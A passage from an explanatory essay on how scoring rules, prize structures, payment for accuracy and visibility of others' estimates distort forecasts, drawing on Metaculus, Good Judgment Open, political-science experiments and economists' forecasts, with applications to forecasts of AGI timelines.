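The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance and give everyone a score of zero for the days after an early resolution. Metaculus did this in 2021 and still does. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they had known about the flaw since the government tournament that made superforecasters famous, where the other participants voted against correcting it. They also said their private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. Good Judgment Open, the public site, last updated its rules in June 2024. They still multiply a forecaster's relative score by the percentage of "possible days" on which she had a forecast. If possible days end when a question resolves, the incentive to start high remains.

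Even a proper scoring rule fails when the forecaster expects to lose interest before a question resolves. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top 1% CSET-Foretell user who was forecasting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, by which time he wouldn't care. A forecaster could treat a question about AGI by 2040 the same way.

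Slow resolution can also make track records misleading. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving "yes" this week and otherwise resolving "no" after five years. An optimist who gives 99% to all ten will look brilliant next week if five have resolved "yes", but very poor once the other five resolve "no". Metaculus therefore counts a question towards the period in which it was due to close, even if it resolves early.

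### Copying, skipping and keeping quiet

Scores that compare forecasters with one another can reward people who know nothing about a question. Suppose two forecasters give 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the copier's Brier score is 0.36 and the other two average 0.40. If it doesn't, the copier scores 0.16 and they average 0.20. Lower Brier scores are better, so the copier beats their average by 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen proved that when a score is the difference from everyone else's average score, copying the average forecast is never worse than abstaining, and is better whenever the others disagree.

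The old Metaculus points also favoured people who answered many questions. Lawsen and Sempere report that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median "with no thought". People who copy the median on hundreds of questions seldom go back to update their forecasts, so their old numbers slow the community prediction's response to news. But a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it slightly after some thought may improve the community prediction.

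Under the Peer score, which Metaculus adopted in November 2023, copying the crowd tends to earn a positive score, because the crowd usually beats the average user. Metaculus tournaments had previously used a Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median, so copying earned zero, the same as abstaining. Most users had negative Relative scores because the crowd is hard to beat, and many found this demoralizing. Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind Peer scores.

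The new Baseline leaderboard adds up scores across questions, so it also rewards people for copying the community prediction on as many questions as possible, though this incentive alone doesn't show how many users do so. Metaculus acknowledges that copying can earn decent scores, and hides the community prediction for longer on many tournament questions. Good Judgment Open subtracts the median score, so someone who copies the median forecast scores about zero, as does someone who skips the question.

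A ranking by average score gives people a reason to avoid hard questions. If a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09, she can expect to improve it only by answering questions where the true chance is below 10% or above 90%. On anything less certain, she can expect her average to worsen even if she gives the exact probability. Comparing her with other forecasters reduces this problem, because hard questions worsen their scores too. But she still has a reason to skip questions where she expects a smaller lead than usual.

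Until 2024, Metaculus' Peer leaderboard also discouraged people from joining a question late. Someone who averaged +20 on 40 questions, then joined another at its halfway point and forecast equally well, would get only +10 for it, lowering their average. Metaculus now weights each question by how long the forecast stood, so the late question counts as half a question at +20.

Relative scores also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanations. Nine of Metaculus' top ten forecasters in 2021 had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast, and the tenth on 60%. One of the ten said he had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because he had realised it was better for him not to share. After a quiet first round of *Forecasting AI Progress*, a Metaculus tournament with a $50,000 prize, the organisers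 required at least three comments from each participant.

Writing comments also takes time, so low comment rates don't prove that people were hiding what they knew. CSET-Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. RAND's archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, yet it records 183,752 written rationales for 200,901 forecasts. A competitive score evidently doesn't stop people from writing something, though these totals don't show how much useful information they shared. Metaculus now awards medals for comments that other users vote for, which gives its forecasters some reason to share what they know.

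### Money and medals since 2024

In March 2024, Metaculus changed how it divides tournament prizes. Under the earlier rule, a forecaster's share grew exponentially with her score, which strongly rewarded gambling. In a tournament with many forecasters, gaining or losing one point of score on a coin toss would have raised her expected prize by 54%, however many questions the tournament had.

A forecaster's share of the prize now depends on the square of her total Peer score, and she gets nothing if the total is negative. Squaring still rewards gambling when totals are small. If she has 100 points and bets 100 of them on a coin toss, she ends up with either 0 or 200, which doubles her expected prize. If she has 1,000 points, the same bet raises her expected prize by only 1%, so she does better by reporting honestly if misreporting lowers her score by more than about five points on average.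 This supports Metaculus' claim that the method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

Tournament medals still depend on rank, with gold for the top 1%, silver for the next 1% and bronze for the next 3%. When Metaculus introduced medals, it said it hoped people outside the site would see their value and that forecasters might list them on their résumés. A forecaster who cares more about reputation than about a share of a modest prize pool therefore still has a reason to gamble for a high rank.

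Witkowski and colleagues proved that if a contest always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. They designed lotteries for choosing the winner that solve this problem, but as of 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no significant competition that had used one.

### Why a leader plays safe

Honesty isn't always the best strategy, even in a long contest. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve her chance of winning by moderating her forecasts, which they call *hedging*. Many organisers have assumed that a long contest makes people honest, and Aldous wrote in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that honesty is best "in the long run".

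In their example, one forecaster knows the true chance of every event, which is always either 10% or 90%. Her rivals know nothing, so they report 50% and score 0.25 on every question. If she is honest, she scores 0.01 when the likelier outcome happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, so she loses the contest if more than 30% of the events surprise her. If she reports 30% and 70% instead, she scores 0.09 or 0.49, and loses only if more than 40% surprise her. Misreporting makes her more likely to win, even though it worsens her score on average.

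Monroe and colleagues proved that this incentive persists however many questions there are, but it may be too small to matter. With 32 questions, hedging reduces her risk of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000, and few people would bother to hedge for so small a gain. The risk would be larger if her rivals gambled on extreme forecasts, as they have reason to, but Monroe and colleagues have not worked out the equilibrium of that contest.

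If a leader hedges, she may publish a 70% probability for an AI milestone when she believes it is 90%. Readers could mistake the lower number for doubt, or for a wish to look cautious.

Two forecasters of similar skill will report almost honestly if each thinks she has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's score. Most contests probably have more than two good forecasters near the top. Each has to beat the luckiest of the others, and Monroe and colleagues still expect them to exaggerate. Even so, they conjecture that one of the best forecasters will usually win a long enough contest. A high rank could then be good evidence of skill even if the winner did not believe the forecasts that earned it.

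More questions reduce the incentive to exaggerate. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, distorting the forecast on a single question lost most of its value once a tournament had about ten questions. But in a larger simulated tournament, with 100 players and 30 questions, a perfect predictor reached the top five only about 10% of the time, while players whose forecasts were slightly off the true probabilities each had about a 15% chance.

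Those simulations treated the questions as independent, but AI questions are often correlated. In a year of fast progress, many milestones would arrive together, so a tournament of 30 AI questions could work much like a contest with one question. A player who raised all 30 of her forecasts would be making the same bet as the three who report 100% in Nora's contest. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that it considers highly correlated.

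These incentives should mainly affect AI questions that resolve within a few years. The Metaculus question on the date of AGI stays open until 2199, so it won't count towards any medal covering the next one, two, five or ten years.

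## Experiments on payment and on seeing others' answers

Experiments can show how much people change their answers when they have more to gain from being accurate. Political scientists have run dozens of these experiments because supporters of rival parties disagree even about recorded facts. For example, US unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% between 1980 and 1988 under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a 1988 survey in which over 80% of strong Republicans reported an improvement, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats.

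Some of those Democrats may not have known that unemployment had fallen, while others may have known but not wanted to give Reagan credit. To tell the two apart, researchers pay a randomly chosen group for correct answers and check whether the gap between the parties shrinks. A second kind of experiment, which matters more for herding, varies whether people can see one another's estimates.

### Paying for correct answers

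*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013), an early version of a 2015 article, reports two payment experiments. In the first, 419 Democrats and Republicans took an online survey in October 2008, with 20 seconds to answer each question. For each correct answer, about half of them earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which made a correct answer worth roughly 17 cents.

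On a scale from 0 (the most Republican answer) to 100 (the most Democratic), the parties' answers were 11.8 points apart without payment and 5.3 points apart with it, a 55% reduction. The true reduction is probably slightly smaller, because the analysis covers only the eight questions on which the unpaid group showed a clear gap, and some of those gaps will have been large by chance. Bullock and colleagues had told all participants that nobody else would learn their scores, so the unpaid gap looks more like the result of an expressive motive than a reputational one.

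The second experiment, in 2012, used 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Payments of between 10 cents and a dollar per correct answer cut the partisan gap from 14.5 points to 5.8, a 60% reduction. Another group could also earn a smaller sum by answering "don't know", which they did 48% of the time. Their gap was 2.8 points, 80% smaller than without payment. Part of that extra reduction comes from the scoring, because Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" the same position on the scale, regardless of the person's party.

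The "don't know" option addresses a weakness in paying for correct answers. Suppose a Democrat thinks two answers are equally likely to be right, and one flatters her party. She has the same chance of winning the money with either, so she may as well pick the flattering one. A partisan gap that remains when people are paid can therefore come from people who know that they don't know, as well as from people who sincerely disagree.

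Prior and colleagues surveyed two nationally representative samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that suited the respondent's party minus the percentage that were wrong in the opposite way. Payments of $1 or $2 per correct answer reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1, though with a wide margin of error.

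The 2008 experiment also tested a free alternative to payment, an on-screen message telling people that accurate answers were really important to the research. Bias was 9.9 points in the untreated group, 3.8 among people who could earn money and 3.4 among people who saw the message. Both treatments seemed about half as effective when the questions mentioned President Bush, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

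The average effect is smaller in the pooled raw data from 44 American studies, which cover 242 questions and about 71,000 respondents. Democrats' and Republicans' answers were 19% of the scale apart under ordinary survey conditions and 14% apart after a treatment designed to discourage expressive answers, a reduction of about 25%. The treatments include unpaid appeals and indirect ways of asking, which tend to reduce the gap less than payment does. The 23 treatments that paid for correct answers reduced it by about a third.

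These results are more similar in points than in percentages. Payment reduced the gap by 6.5 points in Bullock and colleagues' first experiment and 8.7 in their second, compared with an average of about 6 across all 23 payment treatments. Their percentage reductions are larger partly because the gaps on their questions were smaller to begin with.

In the pooled data, the treatments reduced the gap by 21% among strong partisans and by 27% among weak ones, and had no larger effect on people with more education. This contradicts the natural assumption that the strongest partisans enjoy supporting their side most and so would change their answers most when accuracy pays. Prior and colleagues did find that their treatments worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics. Even so, it would be unsafe to assume that the most committed members of an AI camp distort their forecasts most.

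There is also no convincing evidence that larger payments reduce the gap more. In Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, a dollar reduced the gap by 80% and 10 cents reduced it by 56%, but 75 cents reduced it less than 10 cents did. The samples at each payment level were too small to test the theoretical prediction that expressive distortion shrinks in proportion to the payment.

### Paying for forecasts

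Most of these questions had answers that someone could have looked up. Two recent experiments paid people for predicting economic figures that didn't yet exist, which is closer to what AI forecasters do. Participants in both were Americans recruited through the online panel Prolific within a few weeks of each other in spring 2025, but the results differ sharply.

For their preliminary paper *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked people to predict inflation over the following year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024, before the presidential election, and 1,017 in March 2025, after Donald Trump took office. A year later, some respondents would receive a flat $4 and others would receive up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

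Without payment for accuracy, each party's supporters predicted higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. In September 2024, Republicans predicted 7.3% on average and Democrats 2.1%. By March 2025, Democrats predicted 14.9%, while Republicans expected prices to fall. Payment changed forecasts most among supporters of whichever party was out of power, so neither party was consistently the one that exaggerated.

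Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that payment reduces the partisan gap by about 70%. They measure the gap as the average distance one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other party's distribution. With payment, it fell from 8.6 percentage points to 2.2 before the election, and from 18.2 to 6.1 after it.

Extreme answers strongly affect this measure. The median unpaid Democrat in March 2025 predicted 5% inflation, far below the Democratic average of 14.9%. With payment, the Democratic median fell to 4% and the Republican median rose from 1.8% to 2%, so the gap between them shrank by a little over a third, from 3.2 points to 2. Payment also narrowed the spread of forecasts among independents before the election, so it probably discouraged careless answers as well as partisan ones.

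Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, ran the other experiment in April and May 2025. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham asked over 2,800 people to predict official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation before their release. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer of payment and by 0.38 with it. That reduction of about 14% was not statistically significant.

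The chance to earn money led people to spend longer on the questions and made them more likely to look things up. They also wrote down their thoughts before answering, and their reasoning was much like the unpaid group's. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, though he can't rule out a small expressive effect.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Graham's $2 prize rewarded only a correct figure, but Rholes and Wabitsch paid more for closer forecasts, which gives people a reason to moderate a wild guess even if they don't expect to be exactly right. Graham also asked about figures that were due soon, while Rholes and Wabitsch asked about the next year and used a measure sensitive to wild guesses. Neither experiment varied these features, so nobody knows which mattered.

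Graham's result isn't an outlier, as he told Dolan that about 40% of published estimates in this field show no significant effect. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election believed it. They encouraged honesty, asked the question indirectly, and let people bet on predictions inspired by the fraud claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim appeared to believe it. So a forecast that is extreme, wrong and convenient for the forecaster's side can still be sincere.

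### Insincere answers or careless thinking

When payment does narrow a gap, researchers disagree about why. People may have been knowingly giving false answers and stopped once these cost them money, or they may have been sincere but lazy. A Republican asked about unemployment under a Democratic president might think "he's doing a bad job, so it must be high", and only remember that his sister found work easily if he has a reason to think harder. Payment would change his answer under either explanation, just as it would change Nora's whether she was posing or had let herself believe a comfortable 60%.

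Some people knowingly give false answers. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller. Careless reasoning seems unlikely to explain that difference. After Republican politicians had attacked postal voting, many Florida Republicans who usually voted by post claimed in a survey that they usually voted in person.

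Most questions are less clear-cut than a comparison of two photographs. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) told all respondents that unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% and asked whether it had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned President Obama for a randomly chosen half of respondents and the Republican Congress of the same period for the rest. In a sample of 1,425 partisans, 62% said unemployment had got better when the question mentioned their own party, compared with 46% when it mentioned the other party. In a second sample of 624, the difference on unemployment was smaller and uncertain, but a similar question about inflation showed a clear effect.

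Roush and Sood didn't pay anyone for accuracy, so they can't tell whether people were cheering for their party or holding the other party to a stricter standard. Both are possible when people have to judge whether a small change counts. Whether a new AI system counts as "general" is the same kind of judgement, and two forecasters who have read the same test results could sincerely disagree about it.

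Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the evidence for insincerity on divisive political issues is limited and ambiguous. In their view, people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for a political allegiance. Payment may get them to drop a claim, but the allegiance still guides what they do.

Bullock and colleagues found that, among unpaid respondents, those whose factual answers were more Democratic by one standard deviation were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Obama. Among paid respondents, the gap was only 13 points. Bullock and colleagues conclude that cheering contaminates unpaid answers and exaggerates the link between beliefs and votes. Malka and Adelman's argument suggests another reading, that unpaid answers reflect the loyalties people act on.

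The right kind of answer therefore depends on what it will be used for. A government that wants to know when AGI will arrive should prefer forecasts from people with a reason to be accurate. But someone who wants to predict whether a forecaster will leave her job to work on AI safety might learn more from what she says when nothing is at stake.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Experiments on herding change what forecasters can see rather than what they can earn. Some of the most relevant experiments took place on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tracked what each user viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus forecast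 became less accurate.

Users choose how much to view, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that viewing was the cause. For example, they may look at other forecasts more when a company is hard to predict. Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize to restrict the information available for randomly selected stocks and users. The independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. Because of the results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015.

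The same information can make every forecast more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose ten people forecast the date of an AI milestone, and each has independent evidence that is typically wrong by 10 years. If they each rely only on their own evidence, their errors partly cancel and the average forecast is typically wrong by 3.2 years.

Now suppose the other nine see the first person's forecast. Each of them sensibly takes the midpoint between that forecast and her own evidence, which reduces her typical error from 10 years to 7.1. But the first person's error is now in all ten forecasts, so averaging can't cancel it. The average is typically wrong by 5.7 years, nearly twice as much as before. The crowd loses accuracy even though nobody has herded in the strict sense or worried about her reputation, because each of the nine has moved exactly as far as the evidence warrants.

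People also give some forecasters more weight than others. Mendoza College of Business's *Following the crowd*, a university report on the research, says that herding on Estimize had the most impact when influential users forecast early. Still, Estimize was far from a case of everyone copying one person. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time even when users could see one another's estimates.

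The better format depends on how readers will use the forecasts. Readers who plan to average them should want the forecasters to work independently, while those who plan to follow a single forecaster should want her to have seen everyone else's forecasts first.

### When influence helps a crowd

Laboratory experiments on the same question have produced conflicting results. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let some of them revise their estimates after seeing other people's. These estimates became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people in online networks. Groups became more accurate after exchanging estimates if everyone had equal influence, but were more likely to get worse if one central person had most of the influence.

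*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed these two experiments and two others to try to explain the conflict. The four experiments had 2,885 participants in total, in 99 groups, who answered 54 questions on subjects such as trivia, political facts and economic forecasts. Participants first made an estimate alone. Those in the social groups then exchanged information about their estimates and could revise them.

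Almaatouq and colleagues found that the effect of influence depended on how the first estimates were distributed. When most people gave fairly low numbers and a few gave enormous ones, the group's average was more likely to improve after people communicated. When the first estimates were spread more evenly around the middle, groups did better if influence was also spread evenly.

Suppose, for example, that ten people guess how many years it will take to reach an AI milestone, and the right answer is 12. Nine of them give sensible guesses of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 15, and one guesses 200, so the average is 30. After a discussion, the group's new estimate gives one person's guess a weight of one-third and the original average two-thirds. If that person guessed 12, the new estimate is 24. Any of the nine sensible guessers would move the group closer to the truth if they were the influential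 person.

If the influential person is the one who guessed 200, the estimate rises to 87. So a randomly chosen leader improves this crowd's estimate nine times out of ten, but makes it much worse the tenth time. Almaatouq and colleagues' theory concerns how often influence improves an estimate, not how much it improves it on average.

If the ten guesses had averaged exactly 12 at first, any leader with a different guess would have made the estimate worse. Influence can improve a crowd's estimate only if the first average is wrong and the most influential people move it toward the correct answer.

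The benefit in this example also depends on using the mean. The median of the ten original guesses is 11.5, which is almost right before anyone has spoken. Metaculus combines forecasts with a weighted median, so one absurd date has little effect on its community prediction, and there is less error for influence to correct. Probabilities also can't have a long tail of enormous values, because they stop at 100%. This argument for letting forecasters influence one another is therefore weaker on Metaculus than in experiments that average people's numbers.

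*Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Adjodah, Leng and colleagues, 2020) studied people with more expertise, but without a randomized comparison. In seven three-week rounds, 2,037 mid-career finance professionals predicted the S&P 500 share index or the price of gold or oil. Each person made a prediction, saw a chart of other people's predictions and another of the asset's recent prices, and then predicted again.

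Because everyone saw both charts, Adjodah and colleagues had to estimate which one each person had relied on. They checked whether the person's second prediction was closer to the midpoint between their first prediction and the average of other people's predictions, or to a similar midpoint based on past prices. Predictions that seemed to draw on past prices were more accurate on average than those that seemed to draw on other people's predictions, but their accuracy varied more from round to round.

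One round ended on 24 June 2016, as markets reacted to Britain's vote to leave the European Union. In its last week, people who seemed to rely on past prices did much worse than the crowd, while those who seemed to rely on one another lost less. Copying may offer some protection when past trends stop being a good guide. But this comes from 52 pairs of predictions in one unusual week, and people who choose to follow others may differ in other ways from those who don't.

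### Applying the results to AI forecasts

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied payment, identity cues or the visibility of other forecasts on questions about AI. Spiro's test for copying from chatbots, for example, compared forecasts made before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which became available to everyone at once. Any estimate of how much these motives distort AI forecasts therefore has to rely on evidence from politics and finance.

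The payment experiments show that some people support their side at the expense of accuracy, even on a survey where they have little audience, and that paying a few cents can stop some of them. This makes expressive AI forecasts plausible. But the percentages from these experiments can't simply be subtracted from the disagreement over AI timelines. Estimates of how much payment narrows the gap between sides range from about 14%, which may be no effect at all, to about 80%, depending on the topic, the payment and how the gap is measured.

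The payment experiments also involved different people. Most were ordinary survey-takers, and some had 20 seconds to answer. Metaculus users forecast as a hobby and already compete to be accurate on questions that resolve soon, so they probably give fewer expressive answers to those questions than unpaid survey-takers would. But the score gives them little reason to be accurate about the date of AGI, so on that question they are closer to the unpaid groups.

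Forecasting communities' scoring rules have one advantage over payment for correct answers. If only a correct answer pays, a partisan who is 50% sure of her side's answer loses nothing by picking it. Under a Brier score, she would worsen her expected score by reporting 100%. A proper scoring rule can therefore discourage exaggeration on AI questions that resolve, even among people who are very uncertain.

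None of the payment results gives more reason to think that people predict early AI dates for show than that they predict late ones for show. The partisan studies measure the gap between two groups, and in Rholes and Wabitsch's experiment, the group that gave the more exaggerated forecasts changed with the presidency. A comparable AI experiment would have to include people from both camps and report how much each camp's forecasts changed when they were paid for accuracy.

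The harm from shared errors should carry over more directly, because it follows from the arithmetic of averaging, not from anything particular to company earnings. If a few well-known people publish their AI timelines first and others adjust towards them, the average will contain less independent information than the number of forecasters suggests. The Estimize experiments support hiding earlier forecasts until people have given their own. They can't show how large the benefit would be for AGI dates, since AI forecasters may already share so much of their reading that they would still make many of the same errors without seeing one another's numbers.

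## Named and anonymous forecasters in economics and finance

Economists who predict growth and stock analysts who predict company earnings usually learn within months whether they were right. Researchers can compare decades of these forecasts with outcomes, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of AGI. Most of the forecasters publish under their own names or their employers', but some also answer an anonymous survey, so researchers can use their records to roughly check how attaching a name affects a forecast.

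### Employers that want publicity

*Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that prints dozens of named forecasts of the US economy, used to hold an annual dinner for the previous year's most accurate forecaster. *Business Week* profiled the winner of its own survey. The press had little reason to publicize the losers, because firms supplied their forecasts for free and could stop doing so. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum reasoned that this kind of publicity rewards being right when few others are, so forecasters whose employers most need publicity should stray furthest from the consensus.

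Among 1,197 *Blue Chip* forecasts of annual growth, made by 129 firms over twenty years, those from independent forecasters were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus. These forecasters had the most to gain from press attention. Industrial corporations, which used forecasts mainly for their own planning, averaged 0.37 points, banks 0.41 and securities firms 0.52.

The independents also made the largest errors. Only one of 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period, so most would have been more accurate by copying it. Laster and colleagues see this as evidence that forecasters sacrifice accuracy for publicity. But people with unusual views may be more likely to set up their own firms, and may sincerely overrate their methods. The type of employer also explained only about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus.

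It explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. The independents' forecasts were further from the consensus in both directions, so if they were seeking publicity, it didn't make them optimists or pessimists as a group. The same motive among AI forecasters would produce both startlingly late and startlingly early dates.

Laster and colleagues also consider a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists keep calling a perennial bull or bear because they want an extreme view, whether or not it proves correct. Such a forecaster would deviate from the consensus in the same direction every year, while one trying to win an accuracy prize could switch directions.

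### Experience and the cost of a lone mistake

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that forecasters' age affects how far they stray from the consensus, which it shouldn't if they cared only about accuracy. He used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which came from 118 economists and 15 econometric models. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, economists' growth forecasts moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience, and they also became less accurate.

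This is the opposite of Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people start out impetuous and grow cautious. It fits the rival theory that forecasters exaggerate once they are confident of their ability. Established forecasters may also have less to fear from a mistake, or may keep using methods that no longer work.

Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that brokerages were more likely to get rid of inexperienced stock analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate earnings forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy, and they stayed closer to the consensus. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a survey of this research, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013) consider the pattern consistent with reputational herding, since inexperienced analysts still have to earn their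 reputations.

A newcomer with little information of her own should stay close to the consensus even if nobody is judging her. Michael Clement and Senyo Tse found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those near the consensus, and that analysts with good records were more likely to make bold forecasts. Some of the cautious analysts may simply have known less. A forecast's distance from the consensus can't show whether the forecaster is herding, because it doesn't show what she believes.

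### A test that uses the outcome

Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006) found a way to detect distorted forecasts without knowing anyone's private beliefs. In the earlier example, Mara's audience expects AGI in 2040 and her honest forecast is 2035. If 2035 is her median, she thinks AGI is as likely to come before that date as after it. So if many forecasters like her report honestly and judge their evidence correctly, the outcome should fall beyond their forecasts, on the side away from the consensus, half the time.

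Suppose Mara's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. AGI then has a 69% chance of arriving before her published date if she herds and publishes mid-2037, but only a 31% chance if she exaggerates and publishes mid-2032. The frequency therefore rises above one half with herding and falls below it with exaggeration.

Write *c* for the consensus, *f* for the forecast and *x* for the outcome. Honest forecasts should satisfy

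P(*x* > *f* | *f* > *c*) = P(*x* < *f* | *f* < *c*) = 1/2.

The test averages the two frequencies, which protects it against surprises that affect everyone. If an unexpected recession lowers growth, for example, outcomes might be above only 30% of the forecasts that exceeded the consensus, but below 70% of the forecasts that were under it. The average is still 50%, so the recession doesn't make honest forecasters look as if they were herding or exaggerating.

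Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to stock analysts and found that the analysts exaggerated their differences. Clements (2015) applied it to forecasts of annual US growth and inflation in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* Those forecasters also exaggerated, except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd.

Marinovic and colleagues reached a similar result by another method, using 1,318 *Business Week* growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004. They estimated how much weight forecasters gave their private information relative to public information. Forecasters gave it about 27%, while honest forecasters would have given it about 13%.

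Neither method reveals a forecaster's motive, because one who sincerely overrates her own information will publish the same number as one who exaggerates to win attention. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could explain their result, and that differences in forecasters' starting assumptions could make the exaggeration look larger than it is.

### Why some studies find herding and others exaggeration

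Part of the disagreement about herding comes from the tests. Many researchers test for herding by checking whether forecasters who are far from the consensus later move towards it. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that this evidence can be misleading when forecasters differ because of random noise or because some are slow to take in new information.

An honest but erratic forecaster can appear to herd on one test and to exaggerate on another. Suppose the consensus for growth is 3%, and a quirk in one economist's model leads her to publish 4%. The next month the quirk disappears and she publishes 3%. She seems to have followed the consensus, although she never looked at it. On Bernhardt and colleagues' test, the same quirk makes her appear to exaggerate, because growth will usually turn out below 4%.

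Whether exchange-rate forecasters appear to herd depends on the test used. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024, mostly from investment banks. When they compared forecasters' revisions with the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding, compared with 44% when they used the previous consensus. The current consensus already includes the latest news, so forecasters who respond independently to that news also seem to move towards the consensus. The results of Bernhardt and colleagues' test on the same data leaned towards exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that the forecasters differed mainly because of their views, noise and individual errors.

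Incentives also differ between jobs. A forecast that no one else shares can make an independent consultant famous if it is right, but a junior analyst can lose her job if it is wrong. Marinovic and colleagues modeled both incentives together, with a reputational payoff that encourages herding and a contest payoff that encourages exaggeration. In their model, forecasters are honest only if the two cancel exactly. For the *Business Week* forecasters, the estimated weight on reputation was so small that it could have been zero.

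The evidence conflicts on whether herding grows or shrinks as the outcome gets further away, which matters for AGI questions because their horizons are so long. Clements found herding only at the shortest horizon, but Marinovic and colleagues cite research on stock analysts in which herding increased with the horizon. Both results concern forecasts for the next year or so, so they are a poor guide to how people behave on a question about 2040.

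### Taking the names away

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which identifies each participant only by a code number. The economist Dean Croushore wrote in 1993 that anonymity lets people give their best forecasts "without fearing the consequences of making forecast errors". But he also noted that people who can't take credit or blame may be less careful.

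Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's analysis on this survey and found results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark argues that a methodological difference between the surveys can explain both results, and anonymity is an obvious candidate. If experienced forecasters are bolder only when their names appear, that would be good evidence of a reputational motive.

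But the two panels differ in other ways. *Business Week* collected forecasts for the following year once a year and rewarded the winner with publicity. The Philadelphia survey is quarterly and covers the current quarter and the next four, and its participants can see the previous round's results before they answer. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters usually need satisfactory long-term accuracy to stay on the panel. This requirement could exclude some of the bold veterans whom Lamont found in *Business Week*.

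A more basic problem with treating the anonymous survey as a record of honest beliefs is that, as Gemmi and Valchev (2023) report in *Biased Surveys*, its participants submit the same forecasts they give to surveys that name them, out of convenience. Marinovic and colleagues heard the same from people in the industry, and suggest that forecasters may also worry about the survey's editor noticing a discrepancy. If a forecaster distorts a forecast for her public audience and then copies it onto the anonymous form, the anonymous survey records the same distortion.

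Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in a named survey of business economists. This difference is hard to interpret. Anonymity may have made forecasters more willing to depart from the consensus, but carelessness or a different mix of participants would have the same effect.

Gemmi and Valchev looked for exaggeration within the anonymous survey by checking how well participants used the last published consensus. If a forecaster takes proper account of the gap between that consensus and her own previous forecast, the gap shouldn't help predict the error in her new one. But for US growth three quarters ahead, when the consensus was one percentage point above a forecaster's previous number, the outcome was typically 0.57 points higher than her new forecast, after allowing for how much she had revised it. The same pattern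 held for all 15 economic and financial variables, as one would expect if forecasters were trying to stand out.

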